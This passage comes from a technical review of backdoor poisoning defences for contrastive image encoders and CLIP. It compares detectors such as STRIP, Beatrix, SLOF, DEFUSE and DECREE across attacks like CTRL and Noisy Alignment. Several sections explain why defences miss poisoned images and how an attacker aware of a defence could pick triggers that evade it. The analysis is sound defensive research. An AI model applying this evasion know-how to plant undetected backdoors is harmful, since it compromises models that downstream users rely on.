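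STRIP checks images one at a time as they reach the finished model. It lays other pictures over the incoming image and records how much the prediction changes. An ordinary image should give varied predictions, whereas a dominant trigger should keep producing the target class. STRIP measures the variation as entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and rejects images whose entropy is too low. Its detection rates, in per cent, were:

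| Attack | 0.5% false positives | 1% false positives | 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, frequency pattern | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| SimCLR, patch | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Supervised, patch, labels unchanged | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Supervised, patch, labels changed | 0.6 | 30.6 | 59.8 |

Against SimCLR, STRIP does no better than flagging images at random. It does nearly as badly against the supervised attack that leaves labels unchanged, which is the fair comparison because it uses the same poisoned images. STRIP does much better against the supervised attack that changes labels. When the labels are correct, the network can still use the content of the image, so the trigger need not dominate its prediction.

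STRIP can detect some attacks that leave labels unchanged. Pan and colleagues found that it caught every image poisoned by the label-consistent attack, at a false-positive rate of 0.85%. That attack distorts the target-class images so that their content is hard to learn, which forces the network to rely on the trigger. STRIP therefore needs a dominant trigger. Contrastive attacks rarely have one, because they tend to fail when the trigger is too prominent, but some supervised attacks lack one too.

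### Similar failures in supervised learning

Narcissus, the supervised clean-label attack whose trigger is entangled with the features of the target class, defeats most of these detectors without contrastive training. When Pan and colleagues poisoned only 25 of CIFAR-10's training images with it, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time.

So few images are hard to find in any case. Fortunately, Pan and colleagues also ran BadNets and Blended with 25 poisoned images, which helps separate the effect of the trigger from that of the small number. These are the numbers of poisoned images that each detector found:

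| Detector | BadNets | Blended | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| STRIP | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Confusion Training | 24 | 23 | 0 |

Activation Clustering found almost no poisoned images with any trigger, so its failure against Narcissus may just reflect the small number of images. Confusion Training and Anti-Backdoor Learning could find 25 images with a simple square trigger but none with Narcissus. Pan and colleagues explain that the loss on Narcissus images does not fall early. Anti-Backdoor Learning has the same problem with contrastive attacks.

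The choice of encoder can also make poisoned images in a labelled dataset harder to detect. Pan and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, then trained that layer on labelled data poisoned with the Blended attack. Activation Clustering found 0.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 46.9% of the clean ones. With a network trained from scratch, it had found 65.4% at a similar false-positive rate, although the poisoning rate was 5% in that test and 20% in the test with frozen layers. The frozen layers had never learned to group triggered images, so the defence had no cluster to find even though all the labels were available.

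These cases suggest that the older defences depend on the model separating the trigger from the content of the target class. Contrastive attacks usually prevent this separation, but some supervised attacks do too.

### Beatrix, which often works

At least one detector from supervised learning, Beatrix, still works. It measures how the activations inside a network vary together by computing a table of their products, called a Gram matrix. It learns the normal range of these products from clean images and flags any image whose products fall outside it. Poisoned images can therefore stand out even if they lie among clean images of the target class.

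Pan and colleagues adapted Beatrix, Activation Clustering and Anti-Backdoor Learning to unlabelled data and tested them on SimCLR. The table gives detection rates in per cent, with false-positive rates in brackets:

| Detector | Supervised, average of seven attacks | SimCLR, CTRL | SimCLR, coloured square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 48.9 (32.0) | 36.8 (21.3) | 9.9 (28.4) |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 60.4 (3.2) | 20.2 (1.3) | 6.2 (7.6) |
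| Beatrix | 70.4 (1.5) | 73.4 (2.8) | 2.8 (7.8) |

Against CTRL, Beatrix did about as well as it does on average in supervised learning. Pan and colleagues gave it 1,000 clean images, which was an advantage over the other two methods because they cannot use such images.

Pan and colleagues then removed the flagged images and trained new encoders. CTRL's success rate fell from 81.4% to 16.8% after Beatrix, 36.5% after Activation Clustering and 46.6% after Anti-Backdoor Learning. Activation Clustering also discarded a fifth of the clean images, which cut clean accuracy from 85.3% to 78.6%.

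Beatrix missed about 133 of the 500 poisoned images, but those images produced only a weak attack. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that in supervised learning with changed labels, around 30 leftover poisoned images could still give success rates above 30%. An imperfect filter may therefore be more useful against CTRL than its detection rate suggests.

All three detectors did worse than chance on the coloured-square trigger, but the attack using it hardly worked. It raised the number of test images mistaken for the target class from 79 to 435, a success rate of roughly 10%. A trigger that barely affects the encoder gives a detector little to find, and missing it does less harm.

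Chen and colleagues tested Beatrix on CIFAR-10 against stronger attacks, giving it 5% of the data as clean images. They report the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Beatrix scored 0.91 for the patch, 0.97 for BadEncoder and 0.99 for Noisy Alignment. The patch attack succeeded 67.6% of the time on MoCo v2 in these experiments, so Beatrix seems to do well once the model has learned the backdoor.

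A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, Beatrix found 96% of Noisy Alignment's poisoned images, and 95% of the images it flagged were poisoned. If about 5% of clean images crossed that threshold, as seems likely from these figures, roughly half of the test images must have been poisoned. If only 1% of the images were poisoned, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that about five out of six flagged images were clean. Chen and colleagues do not report Beatrix's results for ImageNet-100, where the other detectors they tried did much worse than on CIFAR-10.

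### The decoupling defence

Before CTRL, contrastive learning looked like a remedy for backdoors. In 2022, Huang and colleagues built a defence for labelled datasets on the separate clusters of poisoned images that they had seen in supervised networks but not in SimCLR encoders. It has three stages:

1. Remove all the labels and train an encoder with SimCLR.
2. Freeze the encoder, restore the labels and train a classifier on top. Treat the half of the images with the lowest loss as credible.
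3. Retrain the whole model, keeping the labels of the credible images and using the rest without labels.

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a dog and labels it "lorry". SimCLR embeds the photograph near other photographs of dogs, so the false label produces a high loss in the second stage, and the third stage removes that label.

Huang and colleagues' defence reduced the success rates of BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack from over 90% to less than 2%. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on a subset of ImageNet. When they used a supervised encoder instead of SimCLR in the first stage, the attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded at least 98.4% of the time, so the protection came from SimCLR.

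Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker could replace every pixel and optimised the trigger so that poisoned images would form a separate cluster in a contrastive encoder. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on an undefended model and 1.0% on a defended one. But an attacker targeting the SimCLR stage would do better to mix triggered images with the target class, which they did not test.

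They excluded existing attacks on self-supervised learning, saying these "need to control other training components". That is true of BadEncoder, but the attack by Saha and colleagues, published the year before, only adds a patch to some of the images, and Carlini and Terzis's only changes image-caption pairs.

CTRL exploits the first stage directly, because it needs no false labels and SimCLR itself ties the trigger to the class. In the second stage, a poisoned image of a lorry is embedded among other lorry images and labelled "lorry", so its loss is low and the defence treats it as credible.

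Li and colleagues tested this filter in 2023. The classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean images of the target class, and its confidence varied less, so no threshold would separate the two groups. They did not run the third stage. Retraining the whole model could weaken the backdoor somewhat, so it is unknown how often CTRL would succeed against the complete defence.

The label-consistent attack also leaves labels correct, but it succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against the defence, apparently because SimCLR did not learn the small square used as the trigger. The defence therefore protects against triggers that contrastive training does not capture, and an attacker who knows that a developer uses this defence can choose a trigger that contrastive training preserves.

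### Labels from clustering

Defenders without labels can cluster the embeddings and use the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels for a method that expects real ones. But these pseudo-labels come from the encoder that may be backdoored. If the attack has mixed triggered images with the target class, clustering will put both in the same group. Activation Clustering is unlikely to do better with pseudo-labels than with the true labels, which did not help it.

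*SSL-Cleanse* (2023) adapts Neural Cleanse. For each cluster, it searches for a small pattern that moves other images into that cluster, then trains the encoder to unlearn any suspicious pattern. It needs neither labels nor knowledge of the later task. When Chen and colleagues tested the detection step on CIFAR-10, it detected an encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor but missed encoders poisoned with the patch and with Noisy Alignment. Poor pseudo-labels may not be the cause, because Neural Cleanse had also missed a patch backdoor in SimCLR when it had a classifier with real labels.

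PatchSearch looks for poisoned training images instead. It cuts suspicious patches out of images, pastes them onto others and checks whether those images move to the same cluster. Chen and colleagues ran it against Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100:

| | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 38,710 | 28,666 |
| Share of poisoned images found | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Share of removed images that were poisoned | 0.8% | 1.2% |
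| Attack success rate without the defence | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| Attack success rate after the defence | 61.0% | 77.1% |

On MoCo v2, PatchSearch removed about 30% of the dataset but caught less than half of the poisoned images, which is not much better than removing images at random. *DEFUSE* notes that the method assumes a visible, coloured patch and fails without one. Noisy Alignment's trigger is such a patch, so this assumption cannot explain the poor result on MoCo v2.

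*DEFUSE* also reports a test in which PatchSearch found only 23.1% of the images poisoned by Saha and colleagues' attack. Adding a separate classifier, trained with 10,000 clean images to tell poisoned images from clean ones, raised this to 98.3%. Its training images are labelled "poisoned" or "clean", so it can learn the patch directly, even where the encoder has mixed patched images with the target class. Like Beatrix, this step requires a trustworthy set of clean images, but it does not require their class labels.

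## Tests of defences that need no labels

A contrastive attack works best when training gives triggered images similar embeddings and places them near the target class. A defender can look for this pattern without labels. Researchers who have tried this report seemingly opposite results. In image-only encoders, poisoned images form an unusually dense cluster, while in CLIP their nearest neighbours are unusually far away.

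### A dense cluster in SimCLR

In 2023, Li and colleagues measured the average distance between embeddings within each class, using a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. On their rescaled measure, the distance was 0.0 for triggered images and at least 0.56 for every clean class.

Their density filter trains an encoder on the suspect data, finds the densest clusters of embeddings, removes those images and trains a new encoder on the rest. They found the clusters with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that forms clusters around embeddings with at least N embeddings within a distance ε. They set ε to 0.3 after plotting the distances between embeddings and their neighbours, and tried two values of N.

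| Poisoning rate | N | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

With N = 30 and a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter reduced the attack's success rate almost to the 10% expected from guessing. With N = 100, it missed about 100 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time. A defender who doesn't know how many images are poisoned has no obvious way to choose between the two settings.

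The number of poisoned images the filter missed does not fully explain the results. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it missed less than twice as many with N = 100 as with N = 30 (about 55 and 30), but the attack's success rate was about three times as high (59.8% and 19.9%). The filter's removal of clean images may also matter. With N = 30, it discarded about 5,000 clean images, as many as CIFAR-10 has in one class. If many came from the target class, the new encoder had fewer clean examples to connect with the remaining poisoned ones. Li and colleagues do not say which classes the discarded images came from.

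OPTICS, a similar algorithm that is less sensitive to its settings, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at the 1% rate and flagged no clean ones. It took an hour and a half on 50,000 small images, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN, and web datasets are thousands of times larger.

### Outliers in CLIP

For CLIP, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for the opposite pattern. They trained a model on the suspect data and gave each image a high score if its embedding was far from its neighbours. One of their scores is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF. Let d_k(q) be the distance from an embedding q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(q) the set of its k nearest neighbours. Then

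$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A score near 1 means that q has about as much space around it as its neighbours do. A much higher score means that q is isolated.

Suppose that embeddings are points on a line, with clean images at 0, 1, 2 and 3, a poisoned image at 8, and k = 2:

| Embedding | Two nearest neighbours | Distance to the second | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
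| 1 (clean) | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 (clean) | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 8 (poisoned) | 3 and 2 | 6 | 4.5 |

For the poisoned image, the second-neighbour distances of the points at 3 and 2 are 2 and 1, so the score is (6/2 + 6/1)/2 = 4.5. Adding two more poisoned images at 8.1 and 8.2 gives the image at 8 close neighbours, and its score falls to 1.5, below that of the clean image at 3. Li and colleagues' filter would now find the poisoned images easily, while SLOF would miss them.

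Huang and colleagues computed the scores within random batches of 2,048 images, with k = 16, because comparing every image with the whole dataset would take too much computation. This took about 15 minutes for the 2.3 million image-text pairs they could still download from CC3M. On the patch attack with false captions, SLOF had an AUC of 99.86%, while Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for images with a low training loss, had 27.86%.

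An AUC so far below 50% means that the poisoned images usually had a higher loss than clean ones, the reverse of what Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes. Huang and colleagues attribute the method's failure to noise, since an image's contrastive loss depends on which other images are in the batch. Noise alone would give an AUC near 50%, so it better explains the results for the other attacks on the same encoder, where Anti-Backdoor Learning scored between 47% and 64%.

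SLOF did less well when the image encoder was a ViT-B/16 transformer instead of a ResNet-50:

| Attack | Image encoder | Attack success rate | SLOF, AUC | Clean images flagged when SLOF catches 95% of poisoned ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 99.86% | 0.25% |
| Patch, false captions | ViT-B/16 | 99.8% | 96.42% | 22.91% |
| Patch, unchanged captions | ResNet-50 | 95.0% | 97.10% | 11.23% |
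| Patch, unchanged captions | ViT-B/16 | 19.0% | 71.48% | 79.08% |
| Blended, false captions | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 99.88% | 0.03% |
| Blended, false captions | ViT-B/16 | 95.8% | 88.43% | 62.72% |

The last column shows the practical difference more clearly than the AUC: catching 95% of the patch images also flags about 6,000 clean pairs with ResNet-50 and over half a million with the transformer. On the Blended attack with the transformer, the plain distance to the 16th neighbour worked much better than SLOF, flagging only 0.07% of clean images. The poisoned images were still isolated there, so SLOF did worse because it compares them with their neighbours. Huang and colleagues suggest screening the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains.

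Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the most suspicious 10% of pairs, using a score closely related to SLOF, and retraining the ResNet-50 model. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to 0.0% with false captions and from 95.0% to 0.0% with unchanged captions. An attack that used a photo filter as its trigger still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and one with three triggers and several targets succeeded 15.0% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most cases, partly because many of the discarded pairs were of little use, such as those whose image was a placeholder reading "this image is no longer available". They also found the repeated birthday cake using the same scores.

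### Why poisoned images can look both dense and sparse

Poisoning rates account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues poisoned at least 1% of the images and clustered the whole dataset, so each poisoned image could lie close to hundreds of others. Huang and colleagues' lowest rate was 0.01%, at which a batch of 2,048 images contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image therefore usually has only clean neighbours in its batch, even if it lies close to other poisoned images in the full dataset.

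If this were the whole explanation, SLOF should fail once a batch contains many more than 16 poisoned images. Huang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of the patch attack:

| Poisoning rate | Average number of poisoned images in a batch | SLOF, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.86% |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% |
| 5% | 102 | 99.87% |
| 10% | 205 | 63.00% |

SLOF failed when 10% of the images were poisoned. Raising k, the number of neighbours it considers, from 16 to 256 gave most poisoned images clean neighbours again and restored its score to 99.99%. But with k at 16, SLOF still worked at 5% poisoning, even though an average batch contained far more than 16 poisoned images.

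Another difference between the two studies is that Li and colleagues averaged distances over all pairs in a class, whereas SLOF uses only the nearest neighbours. In Carlini and Terzis's CLIP models, two triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for two random clean images. A clean photograph of a beach is unlike most other photographs, but a large batch may include several other beach photographs whose similarity to it is above 0.78. Triggered images can therefore be closer together on average than clean images and still have more distant nearest neighbours. This might explain the result at 5%, although neither study tested it.

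False captions also isolate poisoned images in CLIP by pulling them towards the target's text and away from images with similar content. When the captions are true, an image's content and caption both keep it near the target class. The detector did worse on images with true captions, even with ResNet-50, where the attack was strong. On the larger CC12M dataset, SLOF's AUC for the patch was 99.50% with false captions and 89.73% with unchanged captions.

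*DEFUSE*, from August 2026, directly tests detectors on other attacks. It scores them by AUPRC, which summarises how many flagged images are really poisoned as the threshold varies. Guessing gives a score equal to the share of poisoned images in the test, apparently half here. Huang and colleagues' detector scored 0.96 on the CLIP attack with false captions, but 0.52 on Saha and colleagues' patch, 0.47 on CTRL and 0.51 on BLTO. CTRL was used on a CLIP encoder in this test, so the type of encoder alone doesn't determine the result. An outlier detector is at a disadvantage when half the images are poisoned, but in a further test with only 1% poisoned, Huang and colleagues' detector again worked only on the CLIP attack with false captions.

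Poisoned images can form a dense cluster and still be entangled with clean ones, because they can crowd into a small part of the region that the target class occupies. Suppose that clean images of lorries are spread over a wide area and poisoned images of lorries lie close together in the middle of it. Many clean images then have poisoned ones among their nearest neighbours, which gives a high entanglement ratio, while the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are mostly poisoned too. A defence that needs a gap between the two groups will not find one, but a defence that measures how closely images are packed can still pick out the poisoned ones.

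### Changing how the encoder trains

DIFT (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses density earlier, in the first part of contrastive training, to find images with abnormal embeddings. It then fine-tunes the encoder on these suspect images to remove the backdoor and continues training on the others. This avoids a second full training run, but only someone who controls the original training can use it. Detection this early is plausible because the attack that Chen and colleagues tracked gained most of its strength early in training.

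Restricting the random crops needs neither clean data nor a detector. The 80% minimum crop that Chen and colleagues tried almost eliminated Noisy Alignment, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 23 points. Removing random cropping gave 0.9% attack success and 36.1% clean accuracy, both worse than with the 80% minimum. Few users would accept such losses in accuracy. Larger crops might also help an attack that needs the trigger in both views, such as Saha and colleagues' patch, because they would cut out the patch less often.

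The CLIP defence SafeCLIP first trains on images and captions separately, then trains briefly on the pairs. It sorts the pairs into safe and risky groups according to how well each image matches its caption, and applies CLIP's usual loss only to the safe group. Huang and colleagues compared it with their own filter on a ResNet-50 model:

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, SafeCLIP | Success, outlier filter |
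|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, unchanged captions | 95.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter, false captions | 78.7% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Blended, false captions | 75.9% | 53.6% | 0.6% |

SafeCLIP kept slightly more clean accuracy, about 17% compared with 16%. It does poorly when captions are unchanged because those images match their text and so look safe. Its detection AUC on that attack was only 46.93%. Its failures on the photo filter and Blended attacks are harder to explain, since those captions are false. This comparison comes from the paper that proposed the competing filter, and it used SafeCLIP's recommended settings without tuning them for each attack.

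CleanCLIP fine-tunes a model that may already contain a backdoor, using trusted image-text pairs. It combines CLIP's usual loss with an additional loss that pulls together the embeddings of two versions of the same image and, separately, those of two versions of the same caption. The additional loss encourages the image encoder to respond to what the image shows, which weakens a link between trigger and target that came only from false captions. There is less to correct when the poisoned images have true captions. Huang and colleagues' comparison does not include CleanCLIP.

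### Inspecting a finished encoder

Many users download an encoder without its training data, so they cannot filter that data or change the training. DECREE (Feng et al., 2023) searches for a small pattern that gives different images nearly the same embedding. On a backdoored encoder, the attacker's trigger already has this effect, so the search should succeed with a smaller pattern than on a clean encoder. DECREE compares embeddings only with one another, so it doesn't need the pseudo-labels that SSL-Cleanse gets from clustering.

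DeDe (2025) checks individual images. It trains a decoder to rebuild each image from its embedding. If a trigger makes the encoder embed a photograph of a dog as a lorry, the decoder should produce something unlike the dog, and the large reconstruction error exposes the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods, using DECREE to score images as well. These are the AUCs:

| Attack | DECREE, CIFAR-10 | DECREE, ImageNet-100 | DeDe, CIFAR-10 | DeDe, ImageNet-100 |
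|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Patch | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

On Noisy Alignment, DECREE fell from near-perfect detection on CIFAR-10 to worse than guessing on ImageNet-100. Chen and colleagues infer that detectors struggle with high-dimensional images, but this cannot be the whole reason for the fall. *DEFUSE* tested DECREE on images of 224 by 224 pixels, where it still scored an AUPRC of 0.95 on the CLIP attack with false captions. On BadEncoder it scored 0.48, even though Tao and colleagues had found that this attack gives triggered images almost identical embeddings. DECREE's search can evidently fail to find a pattern that reveals the geometric signal even when that signal is strong.

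Image size probably matters for DeDe. *DEFUSE* notes that the original DeDe paper used 64-by-64-pixel images. An embedding leaves out much of an image's fine detail, so rebuilding a larger image from it produces large errors even when no trigger is present. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles also differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel.

*DEFUSE* also rebuilds the image but changes both steps. A pretrained diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures, makes a new image from the suspect encoder's embedding. The new image is then compared with the original using embeddings from a trusted encoder, DINOv2. If the original shows a dog and contains the trigger, the new image might show a lorry or nothing recognisable, and its DINOv2 embedding would be far from the original's. On CTRL, the DINOv2 comparison had an AUC of 0.90, while comparing the same images pixel by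 pixel gave 0.61.

Across seven attacks, *DEFUSE* reports AUPRCs from 0.81 to 0.96. Unlike the outlier detector, it worked on attacks against both image-only encoders and CLIP, but its results were much weaker when poisoned images were rare. For the patch attack, it caught 85.2% of the triggered images, and 81.0% of the images it flagged had triggers. In a test set that is half triggered, this means it flagged about 20% of the clean images. At the same rates, if 1% of the images had triggers, only about 4% of the flagged images would have them. When *DEFUSE* filtered a dataset with 1% poisoned images and could remove at most 10% of the data, it was effective only against the CLIP attack with false captions.

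Like PatchSearch, *DEFUSE* flags too many clean images to work well for cleaning a large training set. It seems better suited to checking an encoder's inputs when triggers may be common. It also needs a diffusion model, a trusted encoder and a public image collection to fine-tune the diffusion model.

### A second opinion from other encoders

*The Platonic Defense* compares embeddings directly, without a generated picture. It relies on evidence that large encoders tend to place the same images close together, even when their designs and training data differ. If a suspect encoder places a photograph among lorries while two trusted encoders place it among dogs, the photograph may contain a trigger.

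Embeddings from different encoders have different dimensions and coordinates, so the defence trains a network to recognise which ones come from the same image. The network learns from matching sets, which contain every encoder's embedding of one image, and mismatched sets, which mix embeddings of different images. A second version of the network replaces a suspicious embedding with one that fits the trusted encoders' embeddings. Neither version needs class labels or examples of poisoned images.

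With DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as the trusted encoders, the second version reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on image-only encoders from 99.18% to 3.43%. Average accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, so in most cases the defence restored the correct class as well as blocking the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.47%. On two attacks against CLIP, the average success rate fell to 0.00%.

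These are the strongest results of any label-free defence here, but they depend on having two good encoders that the user already trusts. A user who has them could often replace the suspect encoder with one of them. The defence makes more sense when a downstream classifier already relies on the suspect encoder, or when that encoder is better at a specialised task. Trust is also hard to establish, because other encoders may have learned from the same web data, and an attacker who poisoned a widely used dataset could affect several of them.

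### Removing a backdoor without the trigger

In 2021, Saha and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence, in which a new encoder, the student, learns to imitate the backdoored one on clean unlabelled images. For each image, the backdoored encoder gives a list of similarities to a set of reference images, and the student learns to reproduce that list. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student isn't directly trained to copy the backdoored encoder's response to it.

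They tested distillation on MoCo v2 encoders after poisoning 1% of ImageNet-100:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Patched images mistaken for the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Student, clean images equal to 25% of the dataset | 44.6% | 38 |
| Student, 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Student, 5% | 32.1% | 54 |

The attack almost disappeared even with the smallest clean set, but clean accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off with Noisy Alignment, whose success rate fell below 1%. Comparing the student with an encoder trained from scratch on the clean images alone would show how much of the student's accuracy comes from the backdoored encoder. Distillation is also unlikely to protect the student from triggers such as BLTO's, because they often fool encoders that have never had a backdoor.

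Channel pruning changes the encoder itself. A channel is one of the many pattern detectors in a convolutional layer, and its weights limit how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. The method removes channels whose limits are unusually high for their layer, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on them. Li and colleagues tested it against CTRL's frequency pattern on SimCLR, where it reduced the attack's success rate to 14.3% with a clean accuracy of 80.4% and worked much better than Fine-Pruning.

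The threshold for removing a channel is the layer's mean plus u times a measure of spread. For the contrastive encoder, u worked well between 2.2 and 3.0, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a supervised network. The thresholds can be calculated without images, but Li and colleagues chose u by watching how clean accuracy changed, which requires some labelled data. They also combined pruning with density filtering. The poorly tuned filter had left the attack with a 43.8% success rate, and pruning lowered it to 12.6% but reduced clean accuracy by about two points.

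*SSLDefender*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, extends DECREE's approach from detection to repair. It searches for a pattern that gives different images similar embeddings, then fine-tunes the encoder to stop responding to that pattern. A teacher model keeps the embeddings of clean images from changing too much. The method needs a small, clean, unlabelled dataset, and it reduced BadEncoder's success rate to about 2%. BadEncoder should be an easy case for the search because it packs triggered embeddings tightly. Attacks that spread them out would be a harder test.

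### Attackers who know about the defence

Researchers have also designed attacks specifically to escape detectors of this kind, so success against older attacks may overstate a defence's strength.

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their outlier detector and controlled the model's training. The attacker failed to evade detection, and SLOF's AUC on the patch attack rose from 99.86% to 100%. They argue that an attacker would have to make poisoned images look ordinary in every random batch the defender might draw. A better attack might still succeed. In the *DEFUSE* tests, the same detector had an AUPRC of only 0.61 on BadEncoder and 0.69 on BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP. Both attackers controlled training, but neither attack was designed to avoid this detector.

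*DEFUSE* tested its defence against an attacker who altered triggered images so that the generated picture would resemble the original. The defence's AUC fell to 0.78, and adding random noise to the images before checking them raised it to 0.90. This test used only 50 images. In another test, poisoning up to 30,000 images in the diffusion model's fine-tuning data, about 3.3% of the total, made little difference.

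The abstracts of *DIFT* and *SSLDefender* mention no tests of this kind. *The Platonic Defense* includes one in which the attacker also corrupts some of the four trusted encoders. When the attacker corrupted one encoder, the attack success rate stayed at 0.0% unless that encoder was SigLIP2. Corrupting SigLIP2 raised the rate to 25.7% and cut clean accuracy from 62.5% to 32.7%. When the attacker corrupted two encoders, the success rate ranged from 0.0% to 78.2%, depending on which two. Adding more encoders therefore gives limited protection if the defence relies heavily on one of them.
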